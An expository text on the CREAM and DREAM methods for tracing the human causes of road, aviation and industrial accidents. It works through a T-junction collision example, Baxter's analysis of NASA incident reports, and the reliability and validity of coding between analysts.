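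*Dream 3.0. Documentation of references supporting the links in the classification scheme* (2008) reviewed the literature to find out how much empirical support the links in DREAM had. According to its abstract, analysts had used the first DREAM and its European offshoot successfully in several countries, but nobody had used the literature to establish the links. *Development of an In depth European Accident Causation Database* describes the accompanying revision as fairly light, with most contributing factors unchanged, a few added, and others removed or merged.

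It was right to check the links against the literature. However, reviewers who start with a list of links can look for studies that support each one, but are less likely to discover a link missing from the list. A literature review of this kind therefore gives better grounds for trusting the listed links than for assuming that no others exist.

A link may also be missing because nobody could have collected the evidence for it, even if the connection exists. Earlier versions of DREAM left out several links between error modes and causes because investigators, who arrived after the crash and relied heavily on what the driver told them, could not have verified those links. Naturalistic driving studies, which record ordinary drivers on video for long periods, then let analysts see where a driver had been looking. Ljung Aust and colleagues report that links once judged impossible to check became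 usable, and version 3.1 added them.

Even a well-supported link between two categories does not establish that one caused the other in a particular accident. If many experiments showed that tired people overlook more road signs than rested people do, that would be an excellent reason to keep the link from fatigue to missed observation. But a tired driver who missed a sign in thick fog might have missed it even if he had been rested. To decide whether fatigue was a cause, the investigators have to find out how far anyone could see on that road that night.

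## The search from error mode to causes, step by step

Once the analyst has an error mode, the search for causes is a short loop. Baxter sets out this loop for CREAM, and Ljung Aust and colleagues add instructions for gathering the evidence it needs. Together they give the following procedure:

1. Describe what happened, as neutrally as possible, from the records, the interviews and the scene.
2. Describe the context, and mark everything in it that may have contributed.
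3. Choose the error mode that fits the person's action.
4. Look up the antecedents that the tables permit for it.
5. Keep each antecedent that the evidence supports, and discard the others.
6. Treat each remaining general antecedent as a new consequent, and go back to step 4.
7. End a branch when a stop rule applies. The analysis is complete when every branch has ended.

Step 5 often leaves more than one antecedent, so the search branches. The result is a causal chart, a diagram that runs from one error mode back to all the causes the analyst found.

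The description in step 1 needs evidence against possible causes as well as for them. If a driver crashes at three in the morning, readers will suspect fatigue, so the description should mention it if the driver was wide awake. Ljung Aust and colleagues want the interviews and the scene to provide enough information to confirm or dismiss every category in the tables, and suggest using the list of categories as a checklist. They recommend a mixed team because engineers and human-factors specialists tend to notice different things. They also tell analysts to read all the material several times before starting, because people who start too soon tend to look for facts that support their existing theory.

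### How the context narrows the search

Baxter describes three ways CREAM keeps the search manageable. The analyst assesses the common performance conditions, then works out which error modes are possible in the task, and then which causes are probable in that context. He lists eight conditions: the adequacy of the organisation, the working conditions, the quality of the interface and other support, the availability of procedures and plans, the number of simultaneous goals, the available time, training and experience, and how well the crew work together.

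Suppose the worker who overfilled the tank had thorough training and plenty of time, but a badly laid out control panel. The analyst would look at interface problems and failures of observation before time pressure and poor training. These conditions affect only the order of the search. A bad panel makes a missed light more plausible, but doesn't show that the worker missed one that day.

The conditions also influence one another. For example, a crew that works together well has more time for the task, so an analyst who finds that a crew ran out of time should also check how they divided the work.

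The conditions help less in a retrospective analysis than in a prediction, probably because the investigator already knows the error mode and can use them only to rank its possible causes.

To rank the causes, the analyst has to know something about the context, and short reports often include little of it. Baxter worked from accounts that flight crews had sent voluntarily to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and the shortest was a single sentence. If a pilot writes only that the crew climbed through their assigned altitude, the analyst can't tell how well the airline had trained them, how busy they were or whether they were working well together. The analyst can't use unknown conditions to judge which causes are more likely, so the search still has to cover nearly every cause the tables allow.

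NASA's staff could telephone a reporter for more details, but they removed identifying information before storing the report, so later researchers couldn't contact the reporter. Baxter discarded 51 reports because their causal information was missing or unclear. Long reports could also make it harder to work out what had led to what, because some reporters wrote down everything they could think of in the order they remembered it.

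DREAM 3.2 has no separate list of conditions. The analyst highlights everything in the accident description that may have contributed, which is quicker but depends even more on what the description contains.

### When a branch ends

Because the categories form a network with no last level, the analyst needs explicit rules for ending a branch. Ljung Aust and colleagues have the analyst keep following general antecedents until one of three conditions applies:

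| Stop rule | Condition |
|---|---|
| Specific antecedent | A specific antecedent is the most likely cause of the general consequent. The analyst records it and stops. |
| Nothing listed | The tables link no antecedents, general or specific, to the consequent. |
| Nothing relevant | The tables list antecedents, but none is relevant given the information available about the accident. |

Baxter's version of the procedure also ends a branch at a specific antecedent, but it has one rule for all cases where the analyst finds no antecedent. DREAM's distinction is useful because the analyst can tell from it what is needed to continue. Somebody has to extend the tables if they list no causes, while another interview might be enough if they list causes but none is relevant.

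Even so, an analyst may find "nothing relevant" either because the evidence excluded the listed causes or because nobody could check them. In the case of the woman who pressed the wrong pedal, the investigators had ruled out tiredness, alcohol and a fault in the car. If a driver dies alone, investigators may never find out whether he was tired. The same rule ends the branch in both cases, so the analyst should note which one applies.

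A specific antecedent ends only its own branch of the search, and the analyst still follows the others. In the motorway crash involving the slow, newly rustproofed car, the driver who pulled out to overtake misjudged the gap to the car behind him, partly because he underestimated its speed. That underestimate is a specific antecedent, so this branch ends there. But he had also slept badly that week because of night duty, so the analyst adds fatigue as another reason and traces it back to irregular working hours.

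### A collision at a T-junction

Ljung Aust and colleagues demonstrate the full procedure on a collision between two cars. Driver A, a 38-year-old woman, is driving home along a priority road at 45–50 km/h, where the limit is 50. About 200 metres from her house, she reaches a T-junction where traffic from the side road has to give way. An overgrown, two-metre-high hedge blocks the view. Driver B pulls out of the side road. A sees her too late to brake or steer, and hits the left side of her car.

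A tells the investigators that there was no other traffic. She knows the junction well and that the hedge makes it difficult, and she has had several incidents there. She wasn't tired or under the influence of alcohol, and her car was in good condition, but she was thinking about what her husband might have made for dinner. The local authority has asked the owner of the garden to cut the hedge, so far without success.

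The analyst classifies A's action at the moment B starts to block her lane. A did nothing to avoid B, so the error mode is timing, with the variant "no action".

Timing has twelve general antecedents, and the evidence rules out fatigue, alcohol and equipment failure. "Misjudgement of time gaps" doesn't fit either, because a driver must see the other vehicle to misjudge the gap, and A hadn't seen it. The analyst chooses "misjudgement of situation", because A thought the junction was clear.

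A close alternative was "incomplete judgement of situation", which is for events that the driver couldn't reasonably be expected to predict. Ljung Aust and colleagues reject it because A said she had experienced similar conflicts there before. If she hadn't mentioned them, the analyst might have chosen this milder category. The tables don't list inattention as a direct antecedent of an incomplete judgement, so inattention could then have entered the chart only as a reason for not seeing B. The choice between the two categories also depends on what is reasonable to expect of a driver, which is close to the question of fault that the physical error modes were meant to postpone.

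The next step is to explain the misjudgement. The tables offer no specific antecedents for it, so the analyst looks for general ones and finds three:

- A hadn't seen B ("missed observation"), because the hedge was in the way ("permanent obstruction of view"). The authority knew about the hedge but hadn't solved the problem, and the analyst records this as "inadequate road design". The tables list no antecedents for road design, so the branch ends.
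- A's mind was on dinner. The general category is "attention allocation towards other than critical event", and the analyst explains it with the specific antecedent "daydreaming", which ends the branch.
- A was on the priority road, so she expected crossing traffic to give way ("expectance of certain behaviours"). Ljung Aust and colleagues end this branch on the grounds that the tables list no antecedents for it.

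The finished chart looks like this, with each cause indented below the effect it explains:

```
No action
└── Misjudgement of situation
    ├── Missed observation
    │   └── Permanent obstruction of view (the hedge)
    │       └── Inadequate road design        [nothing listed]
    ├── Attention elsewhere
    │   └── Daydreaming                       [specific antecedent]
    └── Expectance of certain behaviours      [nothing listed]
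```

The evidence for the three branches is uneven. The investigators could measure the hedge, and A told them what she had been thinking about. But the case description doesn't report A saying that she expected others to give way. The analyst infers this because she had priority, and her earlier incidents at the junction are some evidence against it. The chart shows all three branches in the same way.

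The tables would also have allowed the analyst to place A's inattention under the missed observation. That would imply that she could have seen B by paying attention, which is doubtful because the hedge blocked her view. Placing it under the misjudgement more plausibly implies that an attentive driver would have remembered that the junction was dangerous and slowed down. The procedure has no rule for choosing between two permitted positions, so the analyst has to ask what difference the factor would have made at each one.

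### The same collision, coded again

In a later set of shorter examples, Ljung Aust and colleagues code A's part in the collision again. They choose the same error mode, the same misjudgement and the same three reasons for it, but two of the branches end differently.

| Branch | End in the step-by-step version | End in the shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked view | Inadequate road design (nothing listed) | Permanent obstruction of view (nothing listed) |
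| Attention | Daydreaming (specific antecedent) | Attention elsewhere (nothing relevant) |
| Expectation | Expectance of certain behaviours (nothing listed) | Expectance of certain behaviours (nothing listed) |

The two case descriptions differ, which is a less serious problem than two analysts disagreeing about the same facts. The shorter description leaves out the dinner and the authority's request to cut the hedge. A says only that her attention was low because she knew the junction so well. Without knowing about the dinner, the analyst has no good reason to choose daydreaming, so it makes sense to end the attention branch one step earlier.

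Ending the hedge branch earlier also makes sense, but for a different reason from the one given. The manual's own tables list two antecedents for a permanent obstruction of view, inadequate road design and inadequate information design. The branch should end because neither is relevant to what the investigators know about A.

The expectation branch seems to end under the wrong rule in both versions. The tables list five specific forms of expectation, and one of them, expecting other drivers to follow the rules, describes A's case almost exactly. These forms may be newer than the examples. The mistake barely affects the explanation, because the specific form only narrows the expectation. But anyone who relied on the stated rule would try to extend the tables when they already contain the right entry.

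The hedge branch matters more. In the step-by-step version, it leads to the authority's failure to deal with a known danger. In the shorter version, it ends at the hedge, and every other cause on the chart is something A failed to see, misjudged, didn't attend to or wrongly expected. A therefore looks more responsible in the shorter version, although the only relevant difference is that one description mentions the authority's request.

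An investigator would learn about such a request only by asking the right person. A DREAM analysis requires at least information about the drivers and the accident scene, so a team can meet this minimum without contacting the road authority or the owner of the garden. The team will then usually have more evidence for branches about drivers than for branches about organisations, which will tend to end sooner because the team lacks relevant information.

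This makes it easier to fall into a pattern that *Perspectives on Human Error* describes in aviation, industry, transport and medicine. People blame a failure on the erratic performance of those at the sharp end, who operate the system directly, and tend to stop searching for causes early. Under the stop rules, an analyst can't stop at the driver when the evidence leads further, but the rules can't ensure that anyone collects that evidence.

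Even the longer branch describes the problem badly. In the tables, "inadequate road design" covers faults such as a poor curve, camber or road surface, but in this case a garden owner ignored a request and the authority didn't enforce it. "Inadequate road maintenance" would be closer, but the tables don't list it as an antecedent of a blocked view, and they have no category for the garden owner. Someone who read only the category might propose rebuilding the junction, although the written explanation beside it shows that the hedge needs cutting.

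### A separate chart for each driver

Driver B, a 36-year-old woman, noticed the give-way sign and stopped before the dotted white line. She looked right and left, saw nothing coming and drove into the junction. Her chart has a single branch:

```
Too early action
└── Misjudgement of situation
    └── Missed observation
        └── Permanent obstruction of view (the hedge)
            └── Inadequate information design     [nothing listed]
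```

The last category refers to the painted line, which is so far back that a driver who stops before it can't see past the hedge to the left. B's view was blocked because of both where she had to stop and where the hedge stood, but a chart with one link between the line and the obstruction wrongly suggests that the line caused the obstruction.

Ljung Aust and colleagues make one chart per road user because each has their own reasons for failing to adapt in time. Both charts include the hedge, but A's inattention appears only in A's chart and the painted line only in B's. A's chart also doesn't explain why B was in her lane, so a reader needs both charts to understand the collision. Combining the charts from many accidents is a separate technique.

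B was required to give way, so the police or an insurer might well have blamed her. Yet A's chart includes inattention, while B's leads to a badly placed line. This is acceptable if the purpose is to find ways to help the next two drivers at the junction, which is how Ljung Aust and colleagues describe the aim. But someone who saw only A's chart could easily conclude that A had caused the accident by daydreaming.

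### What a finished chart leaves open

After ending a branch, the analyst grades confidence in that chain as high, reasonable or low. A high grade requires that investigators examined the scene while the marks were still distinct, that they interviewed the road users within two days, and that the two sources agree. The grade is low if either the interview or the scene visit is missing, or if the sources contradict each other. Ljung Aust and colleagues let investigators depart from these guidelines, for example when a driver has obviously lied but the other evidence is good.

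Under the guidelines, the grade mostly reflects the quality of the data, not the reasoning that connects one category to the next. If the team had visited the T-junction promptly and interviewed A the same day, the chain about her expectation could have received a high grade, even though the analyst had only inferred what she expected. The analyst must also record the reason for choosing between two categories when the choice is hard, and this record gives a later reader a better way to check the reasoning than the grade does.

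Ljung Aust and colleagues warn that when the analysis is complete, the analyst has sorted everything known about the accident as well as possible, but hasn't necessarily explained it fully. They acknowledge that investigators hate unfinished stories, but insist that the job is to classify, not speculate. In the motorway crash, for instance, the driver who swerved onto the shoulder hadn't seen the car ahead indicate before it pulled out. The analyst records a missed observation and ends the branch there, because the investigators learned nothing that explains why he missed the signal.

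## What the method has found in aviation, road and industrial accidents

A causal chart explains one person's part in one accident. If investigators code many accidents with the same tables, they can overlay the charts and count how often each chain of causes recurs. Counts of flat labels cover only one category at a time. If distraction and missed observation each appear in 30 of 50 incidents, those counts don't show how often the distraction led to the missed observation.

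### Laying charts over one another

All DREAM charts follow the same link structure, so an analyst can combine any number of them. Ljung Aust and colleagues count how often each factor occurs at a given place in the charts, then draw a single chart with the counts in the boxes and thicker lines for the more common factors and links.

Two examples from their manual are similar enough to combine by hand. In both, a 19-year-old who has had his licence for a year enters a sharp curve at 130 km/h, where the limit is 70, skids and ends upside down in a ditch. In the first version he has four male passengers of his own age. The second version mentions no passengers, but gravel covers the road and the curve has the wrong camber. The combined chart looks like this, with the number of drivers in brackets:

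```
Too high speed (2)
└── Misjudgement of situation (2)
    ├── Overestimation of skills (2)
    │   ├── Insufficient skills or knowledge (2)
    │   └── Psychological stress (1)
    │       └── Peer pressure (1)
    ├── Reduced friction (1)
    │   └── Inadequate road maintenance (1)
    └── Inadequate road geometry (1)
        └── Inadequate road design (1)
```

The chart shows that both drivers overestimated themselves because they lacked skill or knowledge. Flat labels would show that lack, but not that it made them overconfident. In another of the manual's examples, a lorry driver loses control of a borrowed lorry with bad brakes on a steep hill he doesn't know. His chart links the same lack of knowledge directly to the misjudgement, without overconfidence. A course that taught drivers to doubt their own skill might have helped the two young men, but probably not the lorry driver.

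The lorry driver's chart also creates a counting problem. "Insufficient skills or knowledge" appears in it twice, once because he didn't know the road and once because he didn't know the lorry, so an analyst who counts boxes will count him twice for that cause.

Combining charts also hides which factors occurred together. The chart above doesn't show that neither driver had both the passengers and the gravel. A combined chart can also contain a chain that fits none of the cases. Driver A at the T-junction did nothing to avoid the collision because she misjudged the situation, and she misjudged it partly because she was daydreaming. If the analyst adds her chart to the other two, "no action" and "too high speed" both lead back to the same box for misjudgement. A reader could then follow the arrows from too high speed to daydreaming, although none of the three drivers sped because of daydreaming.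 Analysts can avoid this by counting whole chains or by checking any interesting path against the individual charts.

### Choosing which cases to combine

DREAM has no rule for choosing the cases, because the choice depends on the question. Ljung Aust and colleagues describe four possibilities:

| Basis for choosing | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | All crashes in which alcohol was a factor, to see what types of crash they were |
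| Context | All fatal crashes at intersections |
| Trajectory | All vehicles that left their lane |
| Event | All drivers who steered left in panic for no apparent reason |

The manual's example groups drivers by context, combining the charts of 28 drivers who were turning when they were involved in fatal intersection crashes in Norway between 2005 and 2007. This grouping makes sense because a turning driver has to find a gap in the traffic, while one going straight mostly has to notice someone else's mistake.

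With only 28 drivers, though, a branch shared by three of them represents more than a tenth of the sample, and coding one case differently would change that share noticeably. The chart also includes no drivers who turned safely. If half of the 28 had had a blocked view, for instance, perhaps half of all drivers who turn at those intersections do too. The combined chart can suggest how a blocked view contributes to crashes, but researchers would need to compare these drivers with others who didn't crash to find out how much it raises the risk.

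### Road accidents: DREAM and SafetyNet

DREAM has gone through several versions, mostly because researchers wanted to use it on new material.

| Version | Purpose | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| DREAM (2002) | Ljung's original adaptation | Moved CREAM from process control to driving |
| DREAM 2.1 | FICA, a Swedish project on the causes of accidents | Became the basis for the European version |
| SNACS (2006) | SafetyNet, a European road safety project | Translated into English, with some causes and links altered for the participating countries |
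| DREAM 3.0 (2008) | Use throughout Europe | Clearer definitions, no indirect links |
| DREAM 3.1 | Video and sensor data from ordinary driving | More detail about where drivers direct their attention |
| DREAM 3.2 (2012) | DaCoTA, a later European project | New causes for motorcycles and similar vehicles |

These revisions improved the scheme but made it harder to combine old and new cases, because the same accident can produce two different charts if one version permits a link that another doesn't. Combining charts from different versions would first require recoding the affected cases from the original evidence.

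The largest collection came from SafetyNet. According to *Development of an In depth European Accident Causation Database*, teams in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and the United Kingdom investigated 1,006 accidents involving 1,833 vehicles and 2,428 road users. They usually went to the scene soon afterwards and interviewed the road users when they could. They coded each vehicle separately with SNACS 1.2.

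Before combining any charts, the researchers separated the accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists, which they expected to have different causes. They sorted the remaining vehicles by how they had been moving:

- The vehicle left its lane, either intentionally (to overtake, for instance) or unintentionally.
- The vehicle stayed in its lane and met something there, such as another vehicle, an animal or an object.
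- The vehicle met another vehicle whose path crossed its own.

Accident statistics more often group crashes by their outcome. Suppose two tired drivers drift over the centre line. One hits a lorry, and the other crosses an empty lane and ends up in a field. By outcome, the first crash is a head-on collision and the second a single-vehicle accident, although both drivers made the same mistake for the same reason. Sorting by trajectory puts these two drivers in the same group, so analysts can count the chain of causes they share. It also separates the lorry driver, who stayed in his lane, from the driver who hit him.

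The groups are still broad. The second includes both drivers who ran into the car in front and drivers who were hit from behind. A combined chart would mix people who braked too late with people who could have done little to avoid the crash, so the researchers divided each group further. When they described the database, they had only begun to combine the charts, and their example was a chart for vehicles that had left their lane.

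### Aviation: 493 reports from NASA's database

Baxter counted whole chains, so every chain in his results fits at least one case. He wanted to know why experienced airline pilots act on false beliefs about the state of their flight, a problem he called "state misinterpretation". For example, a crew may believe the aircraft is still climbing to its assigned altitude when it has already passed that altitude.

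Baxter took his cases from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. To get a uniform group, he limited his search to pilots with more than 1,000 flying hours at commercial passenger airlines, and to incidents between January 1996 and April 1997, when crews had similar equipment and rules. This gave 1,544 reports, of which 643 contained phrases suggesting that the crew had failed to check or notice something, without suggesting that they lacked the relevant knowledge. He read all 643 and removed 99 that didn't belong, including 18 about collision warnings and one in which the plane was on fire. He also discarded 51 with unclear causes, which left 493.

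Baxter searched for reports in which crews wrote that they hadn't noticed something, so it isn't surprising that missed observations were common. The search phrases had much less influence on the reasons he found for crews missing something. The links between missed observations and their causes are therefore more informative than the count of missed observations.

Baxter called his version of the scheme CREAM-AIR. He merged timing with duration and extended the error mode "distance" to cover climbing or descending too far. He treated direct and indirect antecedents alike and left out the common performance conditions. In total, he added four general categories and 36 specific ones.

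The 493 reports contained 510 error modes:

| Error mode | Number |
|---|---|
| Distance | 169 |
| Timing or duration | 128 |
| Sequence | 97 |
| Wrong object | 69 |
| Direction | 30 |
| Speed | 17 |
| Force | 0 |

Distance comes first largely because so many of the reports concern aircraft that flew through their assigned altitude. Pilots who voluntarily report an unintentional mistake of this kind are safe from fines and other penalties, so they have good reason to report it. The table is therefore better evidence of what pilots report than of what goes wrong most often.

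### The leading chain

Baxter sorted the reports by what the crew had wrongly believed and found 126 different beliefs, 76 of which occurred only once. He counted chains only for the eleven beliefs that produced at least 20 chains each. These eleven cover 268 of the 493 reports and produced 513 chains.

In the most common pattern, a competing task distracted the crew, and the distraction made them miss an observation. It appeared in 106 of the 513 chains, or 21 per cent. This is a share of chains and not of incidents, since one report could contribute several chains. The pattern was much more common for some beliefs than for others:

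| What the crew wrongly believed | Chains | Chains with the leading pattern | Chains that occurred only once |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were still climbing to their assigned altitude | 50 | 18 (36%) | 19 (38%) |
| They were descending fast enough | 20 | 7 (35%) | 12 (60%) |
| They had permission to land | 36 | 12 (33%) | 16 (44%) |
| They were still descending to their assigned altitude | 67 | 20 (30%) | 29 (43%) |
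| They were on the ground and hadn't yet reached the point where they had to act | 37 | 6 (16%) | 27 (73%) |
| They were flying the approved route | 76 | 9 (12%) | 51 (67%) |

The competing task was usually a proper part of flying the plane, such as talking to air traffic control, retuning the navigation equipment or looking out for other aircraft, so telling crews to avoid distractions would not help. A better remedy is to have one pilot keep watching the altimeter while the other deals with the radio. Baxter argues that breaking a sequence like this one is more practical than defending against each error mode and cause separately.

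Again, there is no comparison with ordinary flights. Crews handle competing tasks on every flight and nearly always level off where they should. The count therefore doesn't show how likely a competing task is to lead to an altitude error, although the chain explains how it can.

### What the links added

Equipment failure, which appears 11 times among the antecedents in the climbing group, is the clearest example of what a count of categories would miss. In four chains, the failure directly took the aircraft the wrong distance. In five others, it distracted the crew. The direct failures call for better equipment, but the distractions call for a crew that keeps flying the plane while somebody deals with the fault. Baxter found that crews facing equipment failures or bad weather sometimes devoted too much effort to the problem and too little to flying.

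The descent group shows the same thing for distraction. A distraction preceded a missed observation in 37 of the 67 chains. Competing tasks, some of which a crew can postpone, caused 20 of these distractions. Bad weather caused eight and radio calls five.

For other beliefs, the links added little to a simple count of categories. When crews wrongly believed that the ground staff had cleared them to leave the gate, they started too early in 20 of 21 chains, and a communication failure appeared in 11. Only two complete chains occurred more than once, each twice. The count alone would have shown that the signals between the cockpit and the ground need attention.

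A recurring chain can cover different problems. Crews who taxied too far and crews who climbed too far could both have been distracted by a task and missed an observation, but the taxiing crews usually missed a sign outside the aircraft, while the climbing crews missed an instrument inside it. On the ground, Baxter also found six chains in which a poor layout made the signs hard to see or read. Some crews mistook the position of the stop line because airport staff had moved it, and in some cases the old line was still visible under the paint. An airport might not think of repainting its taxiways if it knew only that crews had missed an observation.

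Baxter made one of his most useful findings by sorting the reports by false belief, without using the links. He noticed that the cockpit instruments didn't display spoken clearances from air traffic control, so a crew couldn't check the instruments to see whether they had permission to land. Some crews reminded themselves that they had permission by switching on a lamp they didn't otherwise need at that point in the flight.

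### Comparing whole trees

Baxter also combined the chains for each belief into a tree, and measured how similar the trees were:

similarity = chains that occur in both trees ÷ different chains that occur in either tree

A value of 1 means the trees contain the same chains, and 0 means they have none in common. The eleven beliefs form 55 pairs, of which 45 scored below 0.1, including three that scored zero. Baxter then adjusted the measure for the size of the trees and gave longer chains more weight. The highest value was 0.291, for climbing and descending to an assigned altitude, where the crew's job is much the same.

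He took the low values as support for treating the beliefs as distinct types. But trees built from small samples nearly always look different, because so many chains occur only once. The crews who were wrong about their route produced 60 different chains, and only nine recurred. If someone split these reports into two halves at random, the halves could share at most those nine chains, so their similarity couldn't exceed 9 ÷ 60, or 0.15, even though both concerned the same belief. A value below 0.1 for two different beliefs is therefore weak evidence that their causes differ.

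Baxter also scored how closely each cause was tied to an error mode. A cause got five points in every chain where it came directly before the error, four where it was one step further back, and so on down to one. He added up the points and divided the total by 15 (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1). A communication failure that came directly before the error in 20 chains and one step further back in two would score (20 × 5 + 2 × 4) ÷ 15 = 7.2. He then listed the highest-scoring cause for each error mode within each belief. Missed observation, distraction and communication failure accounted for 28 of the 36 entries.

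Unlike a flat count, this scoring uses the order of causes in the chain. But it gives the most points to the causes nearest the error, which are mostly failures by the crew. An airline's rushed schedule would score low even if it contributed to every error. The reports have the same bias, since pilots can only describe causes they know about. A captain knows he was busy on the radio, but may not know why the airline wrote a procedure that kept him busy at that moment.

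### Industrial accidents and the loss of the links

Baxter retells a railway case from Hollnagel's 1998 book in which the chain of causes extends well beyond the driver. In 1995, a New York subway train passed a red light and hit the train in front, killing the driver and injuring 54 passengers. An automatic brake should have stopped the train at the red light, but it apparently failed. The analyst chose "too far" as the error mode instead of "too fast" because the train had covered the distance between the signal and the train ahead. The problem ultimately lay in the spacing of the signals. The planners had relied on stopping distances from 1918, and nobody had updated them for newer trains and heavier traffic.

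"Equipment failure" and "design failure" are reasonable labels for this accident, but on their own they would also fit a train whose brakes had a design fault. In that case the railway should replace the brakes, whereas in New York it needed to look at the distances between its signals.

In the best-known use of CREAM for industrial accidents, Moura, Beer and colleagues used its categories to classify major accidents in different industries. Researchers can therefore compare, say, a refinery fire with a chemical leak even if the original investigators used quite different terms. The main weakness is that the dataset mostly records which categories were present in each accident, not which led to which, so it loses the links between categories that CREAM provides.

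Researchers can still use such data to count how often personal, technological and organisational factors occur and to see which ones tend to occur together. Recording factors takes less judgement than coding a causal chain, since the analyst only has to decide whether an accident report mentions a factor.

But nobody can reliably reconstruct the chains later from the tables of links, because the tables often allow several routes between the same categories. In DREAM, for example, fatigue can lead to a late action directly or through a missed observation. To find out which happened, someone would have to check the original accident report.

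## Whether analysts agree, and whether the causes they find are real

Two analysts can agree about an accident and both be wrong. Suppose both conclude that driver A at the T-junction hit the other car only because she was daydreaming, when even an alert driver couldn't have seen it past the hedge. Their coding (how they assign the scheme's categories to the facts) is reliable because they get the same result, but it isn't valid because they identify the wrong cause. If two analysts give incompatible explanations, at least one must be wrong, so agreement is worth checking first. It is also much easier to measure than validity.

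In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) call validity a very contentious issue. People rarely investigate the same accident in more than one way, and when they do, there is no obvious independent standard for deciding which findings are right.

### Percentages and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage. If two analysts decide for each of 100 incidents whether somebody acted too late, and they give the same answer for 80, they agree 80 per cent of the time. But if each of them calls half the incidents late, they would agree on about 50 by tossing coins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

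κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is 0.80 and p_e is 0.50, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose each analyst calls 90 of the 100 incidents late. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 per cent, of the incidents, so the same 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Percentage agreement therefore means little unless you know how often the analysts use each category.

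For causes, the percentage agreement also depends on which categories you count. Suppose two analysts each choose five of DREAM 3.2's 52 cause categories for the same driver, and three of their choices match. They agree on three of the seven categories that at least one of them chose, or 43 per cent. If you also count the 45 categories that neither chose, they agree on 48 of 52, or 92 per cent. The kappa for this second count is 0.56.

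### Two tests of agreement

Baxter recoded 25 of his 493 aviation reports about a year after first coding them, and found 94.5 per cent agreement. He calls this figure both Cohen's kappa and a percentage, which are different measures, but their values would be similar here. Chance agreement on error modes would be only about 23 per cent, based on how often he used each mode, so 94.5 per cent agreement on them would be a kappa of about 0.93.

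The bigger problem is that Baxter did both codings himself, so if he consistently misread one kind of incident, the two codings would still agree. He explains that a second analyst would have needed weeks to learn the database and software, the research on human error, CREAM itself and a good deal about flying (for instance, that runway 21 and runway 3 are the same strip approached from opposite ends). He would have preferred to test agreement between analysts, and he warns readers to treat the size of the figure with caution. His check shows that one well-prepared person can use the scheme consistently, which is easier to achieve than agreement between analysts.

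Wallén Warner and Sandin (2010) had seven coders from different European countries use DREAM 3.0 to classify the causes of the same four accident scenarios.

| | Lowest agreement | Average | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error modes | 57% | 78% | 100% |
| Causes | 74% | 83% | 94% |

Agreement on error modes was no higher than agreement on causes, even though error modes are supposed to be observable and there are far fewer of them. One likely reason is that choosing between timing, distance and speed can be hard, as the overtaking case in the manual shows. Another is that each road user gets only one error mode, so two coders either match completely or not at all, whereas coders who differ over one cause may still share the rest. The lowest figure, 57 per cent, corresponds to four out of seven coders choosing the same mode. Disagreement over the error mode matters less in DREAM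 than it would in CREAM, because DREAM's error modes share one list of causes.

Some of the agreement in these percentages may be due to chance. Suppose 78 per cent is the proportion of pairs of coders who chose the same error mode. If the coders used six modes equally often, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.74. If they chose timing seven times out of ten and the other five modes equally often, kappa would be about 0.55. Four scenarios are also too few to show how well coders would do on the next hundred accidents.

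The test probably also makes the method look more reliable than it is, because all seven coders worked on the same scenarios and nobody had to decide whom to interview or what to photograph. Investigators who gather their own evidence would presumably disagree more. In the DREAM manual's two codings of the T-junction collision, the hedge branch ended in different places mainly because one case description contained a fact that the other left out.

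Wallén Warner and Sandin complain that researchers rarely test or report agreement between coders. They also found that testing it can expose weaknesses in the scheme, the training of coders and the way accident information is presented. If five of seven coders confuse the same two categories, the definitions probably need rewriting.

### Why whole chains are harder

Baxter's worked example shows how easily two causal chains can diverge. Air traffic control cleared a crew to descend. The crew worked out where to start the descent, then became preoccupied with cockpit procedures. They noticed how close they were to that point just as the controller called to ask them to begin. Baxter traces the late descent to distraction, and the distraction to a competing task.

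Another analyst could reasonably put a missed observation between the late descent and the distraction, because the crew hadn't been watching their position. The two analysts would agree on the error mode, the distraction and the competing task, but their chains would differ. The second analyst's chain would also add a case to the most common pattern in Baxter's results.

Charts can differ even when they contain exactly the same categories. The tables would have let an analyst place driver A's inattention under her missed observation instead of under her misjudgement of the situation. If one analyst chose the first position and another the second, their agreement would depend on what you compared:

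| What you compare | In both charts | In either chart | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Links | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Whole chains | 2 | 4 | 50% |

Small disagreements also add up along a chain. Suppose two analysts choose the same error mode 78 per cent of the time and the same cause at each of three further steps 83 per cent of the time. If the steps are independent, they would produce the same chain 45 per cent of the time (0.78 × 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83). This is only an illustration, because Wallén Warner and Sandin didn't measure agreement step by step. The real figure could be higher, because analysts who agree on one step then choose from the same short list, or lower, because one of them may stop a step earlier or add a branch.

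*In-Depth Analysis of Crash Contributing Factors and Potential ADAS Interventions*, a study by Seacrist and colleagues of crashes filmed in ordinary driving, found a similar drop in agreement for whole sets of causes. Two coders agreed on the critical factor in 73 per cent of crashes, but on all the contributing factors in only 24 per cent. The median disagreement was a single factor. The coders didn't use CREAM or draw any links, which would have given them more to disagree about.

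Hollnagel and Speziali think CREAM's clear audit trail makes the method more reliable. The trail doesn't guarantee agreement, but two analysts who disagree can follow it to the step where their linked charts diverge and discuss the evidence for that step. If one had written only "distraction" and the other only "missed observation", they might not have realised that they were describing the same sequence.

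### Finding what the scheme lists

Analysts might agree only because they all worked from the same list, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the causes they found were real. Hollnagel and Speziali call this problem "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". For example, people trained to look for a root cause will tend to find one, while people who picture an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese will look for the holes. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, a study of eight accident investigation manuals, argues that every manual necessarily embodies assumptions about how accidents happen.

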